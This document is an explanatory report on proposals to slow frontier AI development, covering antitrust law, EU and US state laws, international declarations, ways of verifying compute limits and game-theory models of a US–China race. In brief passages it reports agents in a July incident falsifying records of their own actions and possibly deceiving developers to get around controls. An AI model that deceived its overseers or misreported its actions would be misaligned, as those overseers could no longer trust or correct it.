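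European law has similar rules, and they also cover agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case for an AI slowdown would be more sympathetic, because the carmakers were holding back a technology that protected people. But the decision shows that regulators can treat a joint limit on innovation as a cartel even without price fixing.

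Companies have more freedom to work together on safety itself. They can usually share information about incidents or write common testing standards, because courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition. The Accord's regular meetings on safety standards probably fall into this category, provided the companies do not use them to coordinate release dates. If they did, the White House's approval would not protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of a scheme to support prices gave oil companies no immunity.

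The simplest of several ways around the problem is for a government to impose the same limit on every company, so that they don't need to agree on one among themselves. Amodei's outline for legislation would do this. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for such a law, so a joint appeal to Washington is much safer than a private deal.

Congress could instead exempt certain safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act is one model. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow the approved terms have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A state can sometimes shield an agreement too, but it must have a clear policy and actively supervise the agreement. The state lawmakers' September letter urging the labs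 to create a pacing framework offered neither.

Companies that do not want to wait for legislation can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable reply makes prosecution unlikely but does not stop private lawsuits. Companies can also act separately. Anthropic does this with its conditional promises, and Irving suggests a temporary pause that others may choose to join. Acting separately is lawful as long as each company decides for itself. Executives who negotiated matching pauses in private and announced them one by one would still have made an agreement.

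## What have governments enacted or agreed?

As of early December 2026, no government has imposed a common limit on how far or how fast companies may advance AI. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, but these mainly require companies to assess and report risks. The international texts of 2026 do not require anyone to stop or slow AI development.

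### Three laws on frontier models

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Threshold | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training; the main duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | As in California |
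| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
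| Can an authority stop training? | No express power | No | No |
| Can an authority stop a release? | Yes, within the EU | No | No |

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three enforcers. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model. Under Article 93, it can order the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

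The AI Act is weak on internal use of models, where the danger from automated research is greatest. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The Act's preamble adds that the duties should not cover purely internal use, unless that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A company that built a model only to speed up its own research, or that kept its best model out of Europe, could argue that the Act did not apply.

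Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking the promises in its published framework. But it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore gave California no way to enforce Anthropic's promise to pause after the company dropped it in February.

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in July shows how narrow SB 53's reporting duty is. The law covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, unless they do so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, so the incident might qualify. The state would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more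 than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The American fines are small for a developer with $100 billion in yearly revenue, which takes in $1 million about every five minutes. The European Union could fine the same company $3 billion.

California and New York both considered stricter rules than they enacted. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to the law California had enacted.

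### Washington: bills and an unpublished framework

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In September, while the Senate was working on one, a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports wrote to its leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. It also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

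Two bills in the current Congress would go further than any state has. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar companies from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. That would slow the growth of computing power, but companies could keep training models in existing data centres.

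Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would have to introduce them again in the new Congress, which the Democrats will control.

The US executive branch may already have some control over model releases. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). The AI critic Gary Marcus believes that officials use it to decide which frontier models companies can release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). If Marcus is right, the United States already restricts releases, but outsiders cannot check the criteria for approval or whether a company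 could refuse to take part.

### What the two powers say they want

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, describes AI as a race the United States must win and criticises international bodies for promoting burdensome regulation. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by such bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In September 2026 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The federal centre that tests and sets standards for AI has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

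The administration's actions have been less absolute than that post. In the same month, it signed the White House Accord with six companies and agreed to talk to China about AI incidents.

China's leaders speak more readily about control. During a visit to Washington in September, President Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). Beijing's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023 makes the same point, but it also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. China would probably see American chip controls, or a club of rich countries with its own rules, as attempts to hold other countries back.

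In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. He argued that rules on AI were fragmented and that a few countries and companies might monopolise the technology. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China issued the same day, calls for shared safety standards, risk assessment, and help for developing countries with infrastructure and skills, and gives the United Nations the main role. The plan would not cap capability or delay any model, so an organisation built on it would do more to spread AI than to restrain it.

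China already controls some AI releases at home. Under its 2023 rules for generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service capable of influencing opinion. Officials mostly check for forbidden content, not for signs that a model might escape control. The rules exempt models not offered to the public in China, so they do not restrict internal use. Europe's rules largely don't either.

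### The US–China incident channel

The US and Chinese governments announced their agreement on 25 and 26 September, after Xi's visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both announcements. The countries agreed to a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese State Council calls it the AI Dialogue. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

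If American AI agents broke into Chinese systems, officials in Washington could use such a channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. But neither announcement defines an incident or requires a government to report one. The United States and China also have not agreed to warn each other of major training runs, a step MIRI proposes.

### The September call for control

On 21 September, 22 leaders jointly published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and from the European Commission. The original list did not include the United States, China, Britain or France.

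The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

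That last clause comes closer to the campaigners' demands than anything else these governments have signed, because it connects a level of capability to a collective response. However, the response is a meeting, and for now the signatories have only asked UN members to explore the idea, without proposing any thresholds.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which was still open to new signatures when its backers published it. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added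 Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face and four smaller companies are on both lists. Japan's Sakana AI is only on the first. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

The signatories made different promises depending on their role:

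- Everyone will work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models and will publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- Developers will also build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
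- Governments will give whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns.
- Governments and companies will share timely information about serious incidents, and will explore whether they need a new mechanism for cooperation.

The shutdown promise is the most substantial because it covers unreleased models, but a company can keep it by building a shutdown mechanism and never using it. California's SB 1047 would have made something similar a legal duty. The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little in countries without such standards.

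The declaration has no deadlines, penalties or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA told Stanciuc's outlet that it lacked means of enforcement. One late change was modest progress. Canada's version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities. The French version, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds verification.

### The UN Secretary-General's deadline

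On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A secretary-general cannot oblige any state to negotiate such a framework. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to press states to meet the deadline.

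The UN bodies that deal with AI have little power. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel can summarise evidence for policymakers, but it has no mandate to prescribe policy. An international body with the right to inspect companies would need a new agreement, which states could decline to join.

### The Manchester Compact and the letter behind it

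Britain will lead the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. On 30 November Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. A transcript by one of the committee's members, Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records the four principles Burnham proposed:

1. Control at every level, so that AI does what people want and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
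2. Transparency, with developers open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent verification by experts, potentially embedded in the companies.
4. AI for good, which includes keeping powerful models away from bad actors.

There is no text to sign yet. The principles are a starting point for talks and contain no threshold, waiting period or penalty. The G20's advantage over Paris is that its members include both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could weaken or block the compact. The timing is also awkward, since many forecasters expect AI to take over most AI research during 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the November summit before acting, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

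The evidence behind the proposal was a four-page letter that Burnham had received the day before from the two directors of Britain's AI Security Institute (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this accelerating development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement. Their main conclusion, about which they also "remain highly uncertain", was that on the present course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

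They were firmer about safeguards, writing that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This is a good reason for caution even if the forecast of acceleration is wrong, because it concerns what developers can demonstrate today.

Some of the alarm in the news coverage came from Burnham, not the institute. The Reuters report in The Straits Times attributes to the letter the view that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript those are Burnham's own words, spoken between two quotations from the letter. Burnham also supplied the phrase "tipping point".

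Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Prime Minister's Office cited another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier models, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. None of these measures gives Britain power over a training run. The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department, and Burnham could only ask the companies to be open with the institute.

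### Which of the four forms has any state adopted?

No country has adopted a halt, a fixed cap or a speed limit. Developers that cross the compute thresholds in European and American law take on new duties but may continue training.

Some governments have adopted weak versions of the proposed checks on AI models. The EU allows release by default, but the Commission can block a model that has proved too risky. China requires a service to pass an assessment before release, but the assessment is mostly about content. The US government's unpublished framework may be another such check. All of these apply to release, whereas the proposals from OpenAI and Amodei would also cover what a company trains or uses internally.

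Campaigners have asked for much more. Neither the Paris Call nor Burnham's principles contain the prohibitions that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* sought. In September, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from three safety organisations, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had made a similar appeal, which Brakel (2026) endorsed for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*. Brakel wanted the limit to last until research had made self-improvement safe, and warned governments not to shield companies from liability in return for their cooperation.

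Governments have begun to describe the danger in the campaigners' terms. Burnham named recursive self-improvement as the reason for his compact, and the Paris signatories listed loss of control among the risks they want to reduce. But no government has yet banned a company from using its newest model to build the next one. The closest any of the international texts comes to a halt is the shutdown mechanism that developers promised in Paris, and under the declaration, developers decide when to use it.

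## Could compliance be checked?

A state is more likely to accept limits on AI if it can check whether its rivals are keeping them. MIRI divides this task into learning where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Outsiders can already find most large data centres, but they cannot yet confirm what a rival's chips are computing and may never be able to rule out small hidden projects.

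### Why inspectors would start with chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and chips. Anyone with access can copy the data and algorithms in minutes, but not the chips. Developers also need a great deal of electricity, but so do many other users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that tracking chips intrudes less on everyone else than tracking electricity.

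Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. As Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all the processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The chips are also expensive and need a lot of power. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s cost roughly $300 million and draw about 10 megawatts (MW).

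| Method | What it reveals | Access it needs | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Who owns how many chips | Records from makers, sellers and owners | Feasible for new chips, with large gaps for chips already sold |
| Location checks | Whether declared chips are where the owner says | Video or software access | Yes, by video |
| Satellites | Large data centres, declared or not | None | Yes, above about 10 MW |
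| Power monitoring | Large, steady electricity loads | Power companies' records | Partly, because other industries look similar |
| Inspection of data centres | Number and layout of chips, signs of tampering | Entry to the building | Yes, but it takes many people |
| Checks on computation | What a training run did | Code, data and weights, or devices attached to the chips | Only in demonstrations |
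| Embedded evaluators | How a company trains, tests and uses its models | Desks and internal tools | Yes, where a company allows it |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Staff who are free to talk | Yes, but nobody knows how reliably |

### Counting and locating chips

Governments could require makers and owners to record every AI chip from manufacture to destruction. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a register would work for new chips, since in the worst case governments could shut the few factories that make them.

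Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these but would leave around a million unaccounted for. If somebody gathered those chips in one place and they performed like H100s, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, in 28 hours. They probably belong to many small owners, but nobody can confirm that from the records.

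Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspection as a relatively established way to check an owner's claims. In one version, an auditor directs a live video tour of the data centre. The paper suggests that checks developed to enforce American export rules could serve as a trial for verifying a treaty.

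Software could repeat the check more often. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 500 km away. Each chip needs a secret key to prove that the reply is its own, so the test's reliability depends on how well that key is protected.

### Looking from outside

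Satellites can reveal undeclared data centres without anyone's permission. The clearest sign is cooling equipment, because a large data centre needs far more of it than most buildings of the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every facility above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that level. The sample is small, but the result fits what engineers know about cooling.

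Power companies' records can also help identify data centres, because a data centre's demand hardly changes between day and night. But aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar patterns, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines. A hostile government could also refuse to share the records.

The table below assumes that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and that nobody is trying to hide the site.

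| Cluster | Power | Can satellites pick it out? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | Yes | Under 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Mostly | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Rarely | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | No | 4 months | 32 years |

Satellites could help enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, since a cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about three years to reach it. They would be little help in enforcing MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same cluster would pass in 12 days.

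Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government actively hiding its data centres could keep clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s secret, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. They reviewed eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and found that these focused more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones.

### Inspecting data centres

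Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, see how the owner has connected them and look for tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this method "currently deployable", and nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with similar work. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines how each of the nuclear agency's tools might apply to AI. One tool, checking a building's design and visiting it during construction, could help ensure that a data centre has no hidden rooms.

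Inspections take many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would combine short-notice visits, hardware tests and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Inspectors on an ordinary visit also learn little about what the chips are doing, because a rack training a new model looks much like a rack running an old model.

### Checking what the chips computed

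Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, and later designs have built on it:

1. The chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained the model, including the code and data.
3. An inspector uses the record to confirm that the declared training really produced the weights in the snapshots.
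4. Governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can train on a large number outside the scheme.

For the third step, inspectors can repeat randomly chosen segments of the training on chips they trust and check whether the results approximately match. A small sample can be enough. If a developer has falsified 5% of the segments, the chance that 60 random segments are all genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of detecting the fraud. In a run of 10,000 segments, repeating 60 takes 0.6% of the original computation. This calculation assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it, but Baker and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed and that inspectors would need further tests.

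An owner could accurately report one training run and still use the same chips for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues would therefore estimate the chips' total work, for example from their power use, and compare it with what the owner declared. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 5% error in estimating that total would be 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. The method is too imprecise to check compliance with that cap, though it could support a limit near 10²⁶ FLOP.

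Inspectors could gather the evidence through security features built into the chips. These features give the clearest view of a computation, but Baker and colleagues doubt that those in current chips would withstand a determined state. They estimate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect that new built-in features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

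The alternative is to attach separate devices that record the traffic between chips or measure their power use. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. Precise checks might need one device per chip, or millions in total. The most thorough monitoring would also require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

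*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a whole cluster and the outside world instead of monitoring each chip. This should require far fewer devices, but it supplies only raw evidence for other tools to analyse and does not help find undeclared clusters.

Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Little of that effort had begun. The main grants that Baker and colleagues found for verification hardware totalled $6 million to $14 million across 2024 and 2025. If governments start in January 2027 and need the full five years, they will be able to verify such rules in early 2032. That may be too late, because AI that automates AI research could arrive first. *An International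 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites independent experts whose median dates for such AI range from 2028 to 2033. In its November update, the AI Futures Project expects AI that could replace the best human researchers as early as 2027.

### Embedded evaluators

Counting chips would not show whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait, because the company may still run the new model for other purposes during that time. An embedded evaluator of the kind Amodei proposes could read the logs and ask staff how they are using the model.

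Evaluators can also see a model before its developer finishes it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, now markets itself partly as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The July incident nevertheless supports it, because one of the models involved was unreleased.

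Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, but Anthropic can make them redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to examine this material and publish conclusions that outsiders can use, and says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess.

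OpenAI allows less. On 12 September, Altman promised employee-level access, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he considers all four organisations good choices.

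The terms on which evaluators can publish matter as much as their access. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but less so for a broken promise. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers should therefore at least be able to learn what it could not check.

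These arrangements are the most advanced form of inspection now operating inside AI companies, but they require the company to invite the evaluators. During a six-week visit, evaluators can assess the quality of OpenAI's tests, but they cannot confirm that the company will keep a promise for years. Their reports would also be less persuasive between states, since the Chinese government has little reason to accept an American nonprofit's account of an American company.

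### Interviews and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues think that methods relying on people are the most ready for use between states, because they need no new technology. Under a whistleblower programme, staff could see some of what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly in person. Governments could offer rewards and anonymity to whistleblowers. Interviews might also expose a violation through inconsistent answers, even if nobody meant to reveal it.

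These methods work better when a project involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or 94%. With 30 people, it falls to 26%. In practice, colleagues' decisions are not independent, since fear or loyalty can silence a whole team. Automation would weaken these methods further by reducing the number of people who know what a project is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might have to train AIs that do engineering work to report violations too. But some of the agents in the July incident falsified records of their own actions, so inspectors could not rely on an AI's report alone.

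Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the consent of the country they are monitoring. However, a third country may be unable to confirm their findings, and espionage adds to the mistrust that an agreement needs to overcome.

### What several checks achieve together

If four methods each catch half of all violations and work independently, the chance that a violation escapes all four is 0.5⁴, or one in 16, so together they catch about 94%.

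The figure falls if the methods share a blind spot, for example because they all rely on the same incomplete register. Let s be the share of violations that none of them can catch. Each method still catches half of all violations, so it must catch 0.5/(1 − s) of the ones that are detectable. If the methods are otherwise independent, together they catch:

(1 − s) × [1 − (1 − 0.5/(1 − s))⁴]

| Violations in the shared blind spot | Violations caught by at least one of four methods |
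|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% |

If verification methods all miss the same 20% of violations, even a hundred of them could not catch more than 80%. Baker and colleagues therefore combine six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, network monitors, power and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A whistleblower programme may add more to a set of sensors than another sensor would.

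A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest part of the verification system. If inspectors catch 94% of false declarations but only 50% of hidden data centres, it will hide a data centre and face a 50% chance of being caught. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to be the weakest part.

More methods also mean more false alarms. If four independent methods each wrongly report a violation in 5% of honest cases, at least one will do so in 19% of them. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages, first asking for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

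### What would remain hard to check

Developers can spread the training of one model over many sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that this reduces efficiency only slightly. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Spreading out the chips would weaken satellite monitoring more than registers or whistleblowing, because it does not reduce the number of chips and may not reduce the number of people involved.

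More efficient training also makes violations harder to detect. At the rate of efficiency gains Epoch AI estimates, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today will need only 10,000 in about 15 months. It would shrink from a site that satellites can easily find to one near the limit of reliable detection. Faster chips would shrink it further.

Research that needs little computation is the hardest to monitor. Baker and colleagues analyse only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Even a project near the bottom of that range would use about ten times MIRI's cap, since 2,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in two months. Checking compliance with the research ban in MIRI's draft treaty would depend mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Of the restrictions proposed so far, a ban on research would be the hardest for states to check in each other, and a cap near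 the size of today's largest training runs would be the easiest.

### Checking without exposing secrets

Inspectors who look closely enough to confirm what a data centre is doing could also learn a company's training methods or steal its model weights. If armed forces or intelligence agencies use the same chips, military secrets are at risk too. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal or sovereignty objections may block verification before technical limits do, though they do not analyse these objections.

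Harack and colleagues propose that countries prove what their computers did without handing over the data:

1. Hardware in the inspected country's data centre produces a short code for each piece of data. The code identifies the data without revealing it.
2. The country later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the earlier codes, so the country cannot substitute something harmless.
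4. The other country's tests run on the data, and only the results leave the building.

The tests may also need to be kept secret. Questions that test a model on biological weapons can contain dangerous information, and a developer who saw them in advance could train the model to pass.

Parts of this already work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined reviewed shared code and ran it on private data without revealing the data to one another. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models but would not trust it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. Intel's count of vulnerabilities supports that caution: researchers found 55 in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related security technology. Harack and colleagues also say the neutral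 data centre still needs a plan, and they leave open what the network hardware would cost.

Even if no secrets leaked, a mechanism that automatically stops chips from breaking the rules would still give whoever controlled it power over another country's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could enter them later with less risk. Governments can do this without waiting for a treaty, and it is much easier before construction than afterwards.

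## Would rival companies and states agree, and keep to it?

A government will sign and comply with an agreement to restrict AI development only if it expects to do better than it would by racing its rival. That expectation depends on how it ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or its rival races alone.

### Two ways to see the race

Suppose the United States and China each choose between holding back and racing to superintelligence. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

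| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma model of the AI race, if China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing gives the higher payoff in both cases, and China's position is the same, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A treaty could survive in this model only if the penalties for racing were large enough to make holding back the better choice.

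Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is really a trust dilemma, which they illustrate with these values:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A government still does best to race if its rival races, but it now does best to hold back if its rival does. It doesn't need to be certain that its rival will hold back. If China holds back with probability p, the United States can expect 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Restraint is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above 50%. Imperfect inspections may therefore be good enough, provided both governments greatly prefer a world in which neither races.

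Katzke and Futerman start from the premise used to justify racing, that superintelligence would let a country defeat a nuclear-armed rival. They argue that something that powerful could also provoke a pre-emptive attack, ruin a country that lost control of it, or let the few people in charge of it overthrow their own government. A government that accepts the premise therefore also has reason to fear winning the race. But they concede that it could still prefer to race if it saw a 10% chance of losing control and a 20% chance that China would otherwise build superintelligence first.

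### How beliefs about danger change the game

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model how a government's view of the danger decides which situation it is in. A simplified version has two evenly matched states. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely 0, while losing control of AI costs both states C. Racing leads to loss of control with probability r. If both hold back, they develop the technology later and safely, and each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races alone can expect (1 − r) − rC. Restraint is the best reply to restraint if:

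C > 0.5/r − 1

Roussel and colleagues set r, the risk of losing control, at 15%, which makes the threshold about 2.3. A government that considered losing control more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good would then hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. The threshold is 9 if the risk is 5%, and about 0.7 if the risk is 30%. States face a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a trust dilemma above it. Two governments with identical interests can therefore disagree about a treaty because one thinks the risk is higher.

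In the full model, if C is high enough, a state holds back regardless of what its rival does. Racing is hardest to avoid when the two states are nearly level, and easier to avoid when the loser would share some of the benefits.

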